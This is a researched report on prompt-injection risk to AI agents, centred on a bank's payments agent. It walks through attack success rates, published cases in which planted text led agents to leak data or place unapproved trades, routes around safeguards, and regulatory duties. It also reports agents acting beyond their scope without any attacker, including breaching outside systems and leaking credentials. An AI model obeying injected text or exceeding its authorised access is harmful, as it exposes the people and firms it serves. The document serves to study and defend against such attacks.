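Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and these accounted for every successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The deployed system was therefore weak in this test because of a filter meant to make it safer in another respect. Claude Fable 5.2 replaced the model in November and still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It blocks about 60% fewer of them, so this weakness should matter less.

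Anthropic calls the coding attacker's conditions highly permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios that the test uses, and real attackers seldom know the target so well. The document has no adaptive test of agents that call business tools such as a payment queue, which would be more relevant to a payments agent. In the tool-using scenarios, fixed attacks had a success rate of 0.0% after 15 attempts, but adaptive attackers have overturned similarly strong results before.

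Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an adaptive test of an office task on models from earlier in the year. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an email assistant whose user had authorised only reading, and had a second model write emails meant to make it send a reply. Their stock emails worked 0.67% of the time. With up to 45 tries per scenario and feedback on each, the attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by getting the assistant to mistake an outsider's claim of permission for the user's own authorisation. The best of those emails, unchanged, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

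OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its GPT-5.6 Sol. This only ranks the two models, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how often its agent will follow injected instructions.

### What a small rate adds up to

Suppose each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of success. If an attacker sends 200 emails with independent outcomes, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. At 0.1% per email, the chance is still about 18%.

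Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can produce a large error. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a screen without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 attempts would have been practically certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Attacks keep failing in some situations and succeed almost at once in others, so the bank cannot tell from an average rate which kind of situation its own mailbox is.

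Anthropic adds that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for one attacker targeting one bank but weaker for a mass mailing. Anthropic notes in the same document that an attacker can send a single email to a thousand inboxes, which leaves each recipient only one attempt to notice. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, about 0.07%. At that rate, a thousand emails would produce 0.7 successes on average. Because the emails are identical and many of the agents run on the same model, the successes would tend to cluster, so most mailings would achieve nothing and an occasional one would work at many companies on the same day.

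### The argument that authorization decides the damage

Several security researchers draw a conclusion from all this about where a company should put its effort. The argument runs:

1. A model reads its instructions and outside content together, with no enforced boundary between them.
2. No defence inside the model guarantees that it will ignore instructions in the content.
3. An agent that reads enough outside content will therefore follow some injected instructions.
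4. When it does, the harm can go no further than the agent's authority and its outward channels, meaning the routes by which information can leave the company.

A company that wants to limit the damage from prompt injection should limit the agent's authority and its channels for outside communication. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that an agent can leak documents only if it has a tool for outside communication, whatever text reaches it. David C similarly advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model can call.

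If an injection into the supplier-payments agent succeeds, the size of the loss depends on the limits in the payment system. If the agent makes one false payment at the bank's limit, the loss is $10,000. If it keeps queuing payments until it reaches the daily total, the loss is $500,000, with the same model and the same email.

Channels that can carry data out of the bank are easier to overlook than payments. An injected agent could leak the terms of a contract even though its mail token does not let it send messages. The agent writes a request to vendor C, another company, for every supplier, and it could put the terms in the text of that request.

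### Whether better resistance removes the problem

The most natural objection is to the claim that no defence inside a model gives a guarantee. Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly, and Fable 5.1 has a clean record on the requests it answered itself, so one might expect the next model or the one after to solve the problem. If so, companies would be giving up useful agents today to avoid a risk that is about to disappear.

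Zero successes in 2,826 attempts is strong evidence of a low rate. At 95% confidence, however, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%, which would give an attacker who sends 200 independent emails an 18% chance of success. The test also used only requests that Anthropic's filter had not flagged, so they may not be a fair sample. Gray Swan trained the earlier of its two coding attackers on older Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so that test does not show how the model would fare against an attacker who had practised on it.

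Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a reason to expect that the rate will not reach zero, however good models become. Suppose an agent receives a refund request that the department head has approved, and another for which an outsider has made up the approval. If the two still look identical after the agent has checked everything it can, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It then carries out the fraud with probability *p* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to one. A more intelligent model can choose a better *p* for its employer, but it cannot reduce the sum.

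The proof is sound but establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only when such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown that one always will. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. If a bank can look up the approval in its own records, the pair no longer exists, because the bank can tell the false claim from the true one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible for a personal assistant dealing with strangers. It is less plausible for accounts payable, because a firm can decide to ignore any supplier's claim about approval unless its own systems confirm it.

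Better models make successful injections rarer, which may be enough for many low-stakes uses. But a company still has to guess at the success rate, which changes whenever an attacker finds a new technique or the vendor swaps the model. The company does know a token's limits, because it sets them.

### Harm that stays within the permitted scope

Muruaga's claim that harm cannot exceed authority is nearly true by definition, and critics may fairly complain that it offers little comfort. The agent has to be able to pay suppliers, so a false invoice for $2,000 falls well within its authority, as would ten of them a week. The bank can work out the worst case from the limit on the agent's authority, but not the losses to expect within that limit.

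An agent's permissions may also allow more damage in combination than any one of them suggests. An agent may legitimately need to read confidential documents and to write to outsiders. Together, these permissions let it send the documents out, and an ordinary check that looks at one request at a time will approve both steps. Muruaga proposes checks that take account of what the agent has already done in the session. He tested them by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work after its first legitimate call, as though an injection had already succeeded. He did not test whether a model would fall for the injection.

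With the checks in place, the rate of data theft in one standard set of tests fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the field, to zero. When the system also compared each action with a declared purpose, destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the actions Muruaga classes as manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The remaining cases illustrate the critics' point. Stealing data usually takes a forbidden combination of steps, which software can recognise, but a manipulation can consist of one permitted action with a wrong detail in it. Muruaga says that his system does not judge whether a single authorised action is the right one.

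A prompt injection can cause harm even when the agent has no authority to act. For example, if an agent may only read invoices and summarize them for a clerk, an injection can still falsify the summary. The clerk, who has authority to pay, may then send money based on that summary, even though the agent stayed within its limits.

Authorization sets the maximum loss from an injection, and the model's resistance helps determine how often the bank loses some part of that amount. If every successful injection caused the maximum loss, halving that maximum would reduce the expected loss as much as halving the success rate. Both are worth doing, but the bank controls only the maximum.

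### What tight limits cost

Limits on an agent's authority can also stop it from doing its job. David C describes a simple rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out on social media: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the payments agent loses the right to pay as soon as it opens a supplier's email, because suppliers have no right to make the bank pay them.

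Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same objection to designs that cut an agent's decisions off from outside content. An agent that never lets an email influence its actions is protected from false approvals but also ignores real ones. Bank staff must then handle by hand every case that depends on an email, which in accounts payable is nearly every case.

The measured loss of usefulness is smaller than this suggests, but not trivial. Muruaga ran his checks on 949 pairings of an honest task with an injected one, and the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other. If the loss carried over unchanged to a bank whose agent had completed 200 invoices a day, a clerk might have to process about 17 to 28 of them instead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the clerk costs and what a false payment would cost.

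Much of the excess authority in the example could be removed without affecting legitimate work. The session needs $40,000 but holds a token good for $500,000, so the limit could be lowered to $40,000. The trade-off starts only when limits restrict authority that the job requires. Beyond that point, a company has to separate the part of the system that reads untrusted text from the part that can make payments, or put an automated check or a person between them.

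## How attacks have crossed from one system to another

Security researchers have demonstrated on real products the kind of attack supposed in the payments example, in which text planted in one system makes an agent use its authority in another. Most of the public cases are demonstrations in which a researcher attacks a test account, tells the vendor, and publishes once the vendor has fixed the fault or taken too long to fix it. In nearly all of them, the outsider had no login to the system the data came from, and the requests reached that system with valid credentials. The cases differ in which boundary the text crossed, which determines whose authority an attacker could use and which company could have stopped the attack.

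### From an outsider's text to the user's own files

EchoLeak, the best-known early case, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could cause Copilot to send out data the recipient had permission to read, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Claw Times reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything.

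Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across the company's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In 2026 the security firm PromptArmor gave Rovo a file containing planted text and asked it to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched both products with the user's own access and sent tickets and documents to a website the researchers controlled, without anyone having to approve the transfer (*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*). The same attack could take data from any other product the user had connected.

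Rovo has an organisation-wide switch for web search, but turning it off did not disable the tool that opens web pages, so an administrator might have thought this route was closed when it was still open. A user who came back to the chat later found ordinary suggestions about tickets and no sign of the transfer. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later.

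In both cases, a permission check on each document would have passed because the employee was entitled to read all of them. The error was sending them to a stranger, and neither company's customers could see this happen.

An attacker can also use an assistant's access without planting text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could start one of the assistant's built-in tasks by imitating the user's click, and the assistant would then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

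### From public forms to customer records

Sales teams want strangers to write to them. Many companies therefore put a form on their website and feed the entries straight into a database of customer records, often one run by Salesforce. If an agent processes the entries, it reads text that anyone could have written while holding permission to look up other customers. Researchers have reported that crossing several times:

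| Name | Found by | Agent platform | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (2025) | Noma | Salesforce Agentforce | Fixed in 2025 |
| ShareLeak (2026) | Capsule Security | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Patched on 15 January 2026, seven weeks after the report |
| PipeLeak (2026) | Capsule Security | Salesforce Agentforce | Reported route closed by April 2026 |
| SalesBleed (2026) | Zenity Labs | Salesforce Agentforce | Fixed on 18 August 2026, after a report in June |

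In ForcedLeak, an employee's ordinary request to process a new sales lead triggered the planted text, and the agent sent customers' email addresses to a remote server. SecurityWeek reported that a domain on Salesforce's trusted list had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and received the data there. Salesforce closed that route, and a year later Zenity found another. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the SalesBleed attack got company names and deal sizes past the control Salesforce uses to remove untrusted links.

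Each fix closed a route for data to leave, but none could stop strangers' text from reaching the agent, because reading it is the agent's job. Salesforce's response to PipeLeak went a little further. The company told VentureBeat it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and it also made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email. Claw Times reports that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak did not fully stop data from leaving.

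It is harder to say who should fix a fault when an attack passes through several companies' products. In October 2025, PromptArmor, which later tested Rovo, built a sales workflow with Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents without programming that OpenAI had released a week earlier. *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes three agents working in sequence. The first read entries from a Google form, the second fetched recent contacts from Salesforce, and the third wrote to prospects through Gmail. A planted form entry led the third agent to email the Salesforce contacts to the researchers. Google, Salesforce and the connector between them had each done what the workflow's owner had authorised.

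The first agent's visible reasoning identified the entry as an attempt at manipulation, and the agent did not act on it. However, it passed the entry on word for word, and the last agent followed its instructions. An optional filter between the agents, itself a language model, had classified the entry as safe. OpenAI already knew that such workflows were vulnerable and recommended several protections, including human approval. PromptArmor left out human approval because it had seen companies do the same, so the test reflects common practice but not OpenAI's advice. The models tested are also more than a year old.

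Zenity had shown a similar crossing a few months earlier at the DEF CON security conference. It copied the design of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Microsoft's tools, connected the copy to a Salesforce test database, and got the agent to disclose complete customer records. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that Microsoft has since confirmed that the injection no longer works. Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar injections.

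### From one product to the credentials it holds

An attacker who obtains stored credentials no longer needs to persuade an agent to act. Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to their mail and other accounts. In October 2026 the research team Salt Labs showed that an email could make Manus run code on the server where it works. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised the email as malicious and alerted its owner, but only after the code had run.

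A safeguard had interrupted Manus in time when the email was plainer. Salt Labs showed that an outsider could run programs in the agent's working environment, but because the test code was harmless, the test did not show how many credentials a hostile program would have found there. The team reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such findings, and it has since been fixed. If a payments agent also warned only after acting, the bank would hear about a false invoice after the money had left.

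Criminals did reach stored credentials in June 2026, at Klue, a company whose software gathers sales information from its customers' other systems. To do that, Klue held access tokens for those customers' accounts with Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Slack and others. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) follows the account of one victim, the security company Huntress:

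- On 11 June the attackers entered Klue's systems with a long-unused credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They added code that collected customers' tokens, and used the tokens to copy customer records.
- On 13 June Klue sent its customers a general alert that did not say which of them were affected.
- On 16 June Huntress staff received emails giving the company 48 hours to make contact.
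- On 17 June Salesforce disabled its connection to Klue's app.

Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords or payment card data. Huntress attributes the theft to an extortion group that calls itself Icarus. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that the security vendor Tanium was also affected. Klue revoked the tokens and removed the attackers' code.

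The Klue theft involved no prompt injection. As in the Drift breach a year earlier, one intermediary's tokens gave access to many customers' records. The theft matters for agents because their connectors depend on the same kind of token. Salesforce received requests with valid tokens from a connection its customers had approved, so it could detect a problem only from unusual activity. If vendor C in the payments example kept a token for the bank's mailbox, a thief with access to vendor C's systems could read the bank's invoices without sending the bank an email.

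### From one agent to another

Agents pass each other text, and an agent may check a request less carefully when it comes from an agent it works with than when it comes from an unknown source. *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, published by WorkOS, which sells login and authorisation software, describes two demonstrations from late 2025.

In September the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack he called Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation. An attacker who had taken over GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, could use it to change the settings of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same computer. When Claude Code next started, it loaded the altered settings and ran the attacker's code. Both agents ran with the developer's file permissions. The fault arose from how the two vendors' products interacted, since Copilot could write files that Claude Code treated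 as its owner's instructions.

Two months later Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published Agent Session Smuggling, about agents that communicate over A2A. Over a long exchange, a hostile research assistant gradually led a financial assistant to place stock trades that the user had not approved. The financial assistant used authority that the user had given it for other purposes. Each message looked harmless on its own, and WorkOS observes that all the tokens would have been correctly issued.

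Vendor C's agent is in much the same position in the payments chain. The bank has asked for its opinion, and because an A2A task can pause for questions, Vendor C's agent can converse with the bank's agent as well as return a report. Unit 42's technique exploits that kind of conversation rather than a coding error, so vendors have no single fault to patch.

Agents inside one company's platform can recruit each other too. ServiceNow sells software for handling support requests, and its agents can call on one another for help. Late in 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni planted an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that handled the ticket did not need to be able to read customer records or send email itself, because it called on other agents that could. Together they leaked the data.

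ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello believes that only a human check would fix the problem, though he accepts that this would defeat much of the purpose of automation. He also asks for a smaller change, which seems reasonable, that would leave the feature off until customers switch it on.

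A flaw in ChatGPT let text pass between the accounts of unrelated customers. OpenAI runs each user's code in a separate container, a sealed-off space on its servers, but all the containers could reach the same internal store of software packages. Check Point Research found that one account could read notes that another had left there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how the researchers used the store to deliver instructions to a victim's session and to collect email from the victim's connected Gmail account.

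The attack still required the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that the attacker had prepared. OpenAI has shut down that store. The data an attacker could steal would have depended on which accounts the victim had connected. With none connected, the attacker could have taken only the contents of the chat.

### From one protocol to another

The bank's host uses both MCP and A2A. *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would run alone, and that an attacker can enter through one and use the trust between the two to gain abilities that only the other provides. An agent misled through a tool might pass an order to a second agent that trusts it. A hostile agent might pose as a trusted one to gain access to tools. In the payments example, the host could read a planted sentence in a contract over MCP, and that sentence could end up in the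 task the bank sends over A2A. Vendor C's agent would see only a request from its customer.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who coined the term, then looked for such flaws in working systems. Over about five months, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged vulnerabilities he had found. The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* describes his attacks as proofs of concept. It explains that each protocol protects its own entry point but nobody monitors what passes between protocols.

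The flaws with published details vary widely in severity. Google's flaw, in a tool that connects agents to databases, scored 8 out of 10. Infobae reports that an attacker could change one of the tool's inputs to make it send a request to an internal service closed to outsiders. Google now restricts the addresses the tool may contact. Rapid7's flaw scored 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

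Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec doubts that protocol pivoting is a new kind of attack and considers it a variety of prompt injection, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He has a good case. The Google flaw is even more familiar, since web programmers have long known that a server must check where it sends requests. Unlike prompt injection, a missing check can be fixed completely. The combination still deserves attention because an outsider who could never contact Google's tool directly might reach it through an agent that can.

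Ordinary security mistakes are common in MCP servers. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Mohiuddin, 2026), an IETF draft, catalogues the recurring ones. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found flaws in MCP servers for the databases Apache Doris and Apache Pinot and for a database service run by Alibaba. The flaws included missing login checks and an SQL injection, and the one in Apache Pinot's server received the maximum severity score of 10.

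### What criminals have done

Criminals have started to try prompt injection. Google found that injections on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise indicates growing interest, though an injection does harm only if an agent reads and follows it. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to aim these attacks at agents.

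The clearest evidence comes from email, which is also the channel that matters most for a payments agent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda found phishing messages that contain hidden instructions and are designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Such attempts will probably spread even if they seldom work, because a gang that already sends phishing emails in bulk can add text for the assistants with almost no extra effort.

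The attackers in the Drift and Klue thefts took a great deal of data without using prompt injection. Stolen tokens probably suit criminals better than injection for now, because a thief who steals one vendor's store of tokens can open many companies' accounts with certainty, while an injection has to succeed against each agent separately. That advantage will shrink as more agents hold authority worth stealing.

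Evidence about regulated firms is harder to find. JPMorgan is the only bank among the organisations in Mohiuddin's work, and it acknowledged a vulnerability, not a theft. The victims named in the Klue case are security companies. A bank that lost money through an injected agent might tell its supervisor and its insurer but not the public. It might not even know that injection caused the loss, because the payment log would show a valid token and a supplier's bank details, as it would in an ordinary invoice fraud.

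### Why a list of cases gives no rate

Estimating how often injections succeed requires knowing how many agents are running, how much hostile text they read, and how often they follow the instructions in it. Published cases give partial information about the last of these and none about the first two. Researchers choose popular products to test and seldom publish failed attempts. Agentforce appears three times in the table above, which may be because it is weaker than its rivals or only because more people have tested it.

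Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. ServiceNow classed its agents' behaviour as a design choice, and OpenAI treats the weakness in Agent Builder as a known limitation. Neither case would therefore appear in a count of vulnerabilities that vendors have confirmed and fixed.

Incident counts have the opposite fault. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on ShareLeak and PipeLeak, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), treats the flaws as "exploited in practice" and as direct harm to property. Capsule Security had found the flaws through research, reported them and published the results, so a reader who trusted the entry would count a laboratory test as a theft.

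Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found the flaws it was looking for in three, or roughly 1%. That figure covers only those software flaws and does not measure how often the servers are attacked. If the rate held for each server independently, a bank running 20 such servers would have about an 18% chance of having at least one with a flaw like these.

The disclosures are better evidence of what is possible than of how often attacks happen. Text written by outsiders has caused products from several of the largest software vendors to leak data, and sometimes a new route worked after an earlier one was fixed. A firm can therefore reasonably assume that its own agent is open to the same attacks, though it cannot predict how many attempts it will face this year.

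### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Agents also cross these boundaries when nobody has planted malicious instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two months later it emerged that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a national health database in Australia during research. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes both incidents as agents acting outside their intended scope. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may have to investigate tens of thousands of agent-related breaches. Even if most prove trivial, that is far more than the number of published injection cases.

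Those agents were pursuing difficult goals with a great deal of freedom, but quieter incidents also happen during office tasks. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two that NordLayer, a security company, found with its own monitoring product. In one, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes to a program, and the project's instructions pointed it to a file that held an access token, along with production passwords and credentials for a personnel system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

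When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant collected every setting in the computer's working environment and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the passwords. Nobody had tried to steal anything, and the assistant had found the file by following its instructions. The company had presumably chosen to use the outside service but had no reason to give it those passwords.

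In the other case, a company's MCP connection blocked an employee's assistant from the company's Confluence pages. The employee asked whether creating an access token might provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The idea came from the employee, who may have wanted only to finish a task, so it would be wrong to describe this as an AI escaping its limits.

A filter for planted text would have found nothing in either case. These assistants were trying to complete their users' work, whereas an injected agent serves an outsider, but the same limit would stop both kinds of agent. In the Confluence case, the company had closed one connection to its documents but still let employees create tokens that opened another.

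## What regulated firms remain responsible for

A regulated firm can hand a task to another company, but it keeps its legal duties. US bank regulators wrote in their 2023 guidance on vendors that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish or remove" its responsibilities (Federal Register, 2023). The reasoning, which predates AI, is that a bank may take deposits and make payments only because a government has licensed it, and the licence carries conditions. If a contract could transfer those conditions to a supplier, a bank could escape them by outsourcing the work.

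The principle is easy to apply when a bank hires one company and can inspect its work. But the supplier-payments agent depends on several vendors, and the bank cannot see how vendor C's agent, or a fourth company working for vendor C, produces an answer. The bank has to make up for this lack of visibility through its choice of vendors, its contract terms and the limits it sets on its own agent.

### Binding rules, guidance and examiners' aids

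Most of what financial regulators have written specifically about agents is not binding. A regulator can punish a firm for breaking a binding rule, but not merely for departing from guidance, which describes practices the regulator considers sound. An examiner's aid lists considerations for the regulator's own staff.

Some of these documents come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities around the world.

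| Document | Legal force | Bearing on agents |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokerage firms | Requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, whatever the technology |
| FINRA's 2026 report and January 2026 observations | Commentary, no new duties | List risks and questions for firms to consider |
| US guidance on third parties (2023) | Guidance, which regulators propose to replace | Leaves responsibility with the bank |
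| US model-risk guidance (April 2026) | Guidance | Leaves out generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Examiner's aid | Covers agents' permissions, oversight and vendors |
| FSB practices (October 2026) | International recommendations | Ask firms to define when an agent needs human approval |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding on EU financial firms since January 2025 | Regulates contracts with technology vendors |
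| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, but only from December 2027 and August 2028 | Require human oversight and logs for listed uses |
| HIPAA rules | Binding on US health-care organisations and their vendors | Limit which people and programs may use patient records |

Guidance can be more binding than its name suggests. Regulators issued model-risk guidance in 2011, and examiners expected banks to follow it. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this guidance was a rule. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the April replacement, says that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism.

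In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation completed a rule on when they may criticise a bank. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices* explains that examiners can still issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand to correct a problem, for any violation of banking law, even one that is not material. Such a finding can lead to fines, though the agencies intend to reserve it for substantive violations.

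Other laws also apply to agents, even though they don't mention them. Under US sanctions law, for example, a bank that pays a sanctioned company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who the company was. If a planted email caused the bank's agent to make that payment, the bank could not defend itself by arguing that the guidance on agents is voluntary.

### What US bank examiners may ask about an agent

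The April guidance covers models in the older sense of quantitative methods that turn data into numerical estimates, such as credit scores. The regulators left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and planned to ask banks about their use of it. The American Banker article accepts that the old approach did not suit language models but criticises the regulators for not replacing it.

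On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, the first on AI from a federal bank regulator, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). US federal agencies have called AI "Super Intelligence" since an executive order this autumn, so the framework also covers ordinary office assistants.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. For the payments agent, purpose covers the actions it may take, risk covers the consequences of wrong ones, and control means preventing them. Oversight means deciding who watches the agent and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure while still paying its suppliers. Assurance is the evidence that all this works, and the OCC includes vendor risk under this pillar.

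Examiners can also sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its output, and whether the technology comes from outside the bank. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as the most critical and Tier 4 as the lowest risk, with people in control and no customer or financial data exposed. The OCC's examples, quoted in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), put instant credit decisions in Tier 1 and an agent's messages to customers in Tier 2.

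An agent that pays suppliers without asking anyone looks like Tier 1, because it acts alone and the money is hard to get back. The bank could argue for Tier 2, since the agent touches no customer's account and can lose at most $500,000 in a day, which a large bank can absorb. The framework has no scoring formula to settle the question. It is clear, however, that sophistication alone does not make a model riskier. A simple program that can start transactions may need more control than an advanced one that only drafts text. By the same reasoning, a read-only invoice assistant changes tier when the bank connects it to the payment tool.

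In the component on an agent's purpose, the OCC suggests that a bank may describe the agent's limits in terms it can test, and that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result appears reasonable, a point Mayer Brown highlights. For example, "pays invoices" only describes a capability, while "pays only suppliers on the approved list, up to the contract price" is a limit that software can check. If planted text made the agent pay a genuine invoice outside those terms, the bank might lose no money but still have to explain a control failure.

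The OCC does not expect banks to measure themselves against the framework, and most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. Law firms advise banks to prepare anyway. They have an interest in giving that advice, but an examiner who has the framework will probably ask the questions in it. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors gave state examiners a comparable framework in September.

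### How far down the chain a bank must look

The OCC's framework extends to fourth parties, the companies a vendor relies on. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a vendor builds its product on the model of a company that the bank has no contract with and may not know about. The bank is still accountable if the product leaks data or harms a customer.

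Another proposal would relax expectations for how banks oversee subcontractors. On 11 September the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed replacing the 2023 guidance, which they say examiners had applied as a checklist. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a vendor's use of a subcontractor would no longer create a presumption that the bank should oversee the subcontractor directly. The bank would instead examine how vendor C manages its own suppliers. Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) describes a joint report from May in which banks and fintech companies asked for this change.

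The two documents are compatible, but together they would give the bank less reason to investigate the fourth company while leaving it just as responsible for that company's mistakes. This would reduce the bank's work, which matters because a bank with hundreds of vendors cannot inspect all of their suppliers. For agents, the difficulty is that a hand-over may happen while a task is running, so vendor C's list of suppliers might not include the agent that its own agent consulted.

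The draft would reserve close oversight for vendors whose failure could cause a non-trivial violation of law, material financial harm or serious disruption, and only where that outcome has a material likelihood. Nobody can yet estimate that likelihood well for prompt injection, because the published cases don't include a rate, so a bank could defend either a high or a low rating for vendor C. The draft is stricter about vendors that withhold information the bank reasonably needs, in which case public sources may not be enough to justify the relationship. This matters for an agent whose workings are hidden under A2A.

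The 2023 guidance on third-party risk management stays in effect until federal regulators adopt a replacement. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments on the proposed version. The proposal would not reduce banks' liability when vendors carry out regulated activities for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

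The Bank Service Company Act also lets regulators directly examine services that other companies perform for banks. In September, regulators proposed closer supervision of core providers, the companies that run many banks' basic account systems, on the grounds that some of them tell their client banks too little (Campbell (2026), *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A small company that verifies suppliers is unlikely to get such attention soon.

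Since 2022, a US bank has had to tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. A company that provides it with banking services must alert the bank when an incident disrupts those services for four hours or more. This rule for vendors suits outages better than attacks on agents. If someone plants text that makes vendor C's agent approve a false supplier, the service keeps running, so the four-hour test may not be met. The bank has to require that warning by contract. Mayer Brown advises banks to write into the agreement what authority the agent has and when it must stop for a person, and to require reports of any action outside that authority.

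### Vendor contracts under European law

DORA turns the American principle into law. Under Article 28, a financial firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its obligations. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, which must cover matters including where the vendor processes data and how it will help in an incident. For services that support a critical or important function, the firm also needs the right to audit the vendor and a plan for leaving it.

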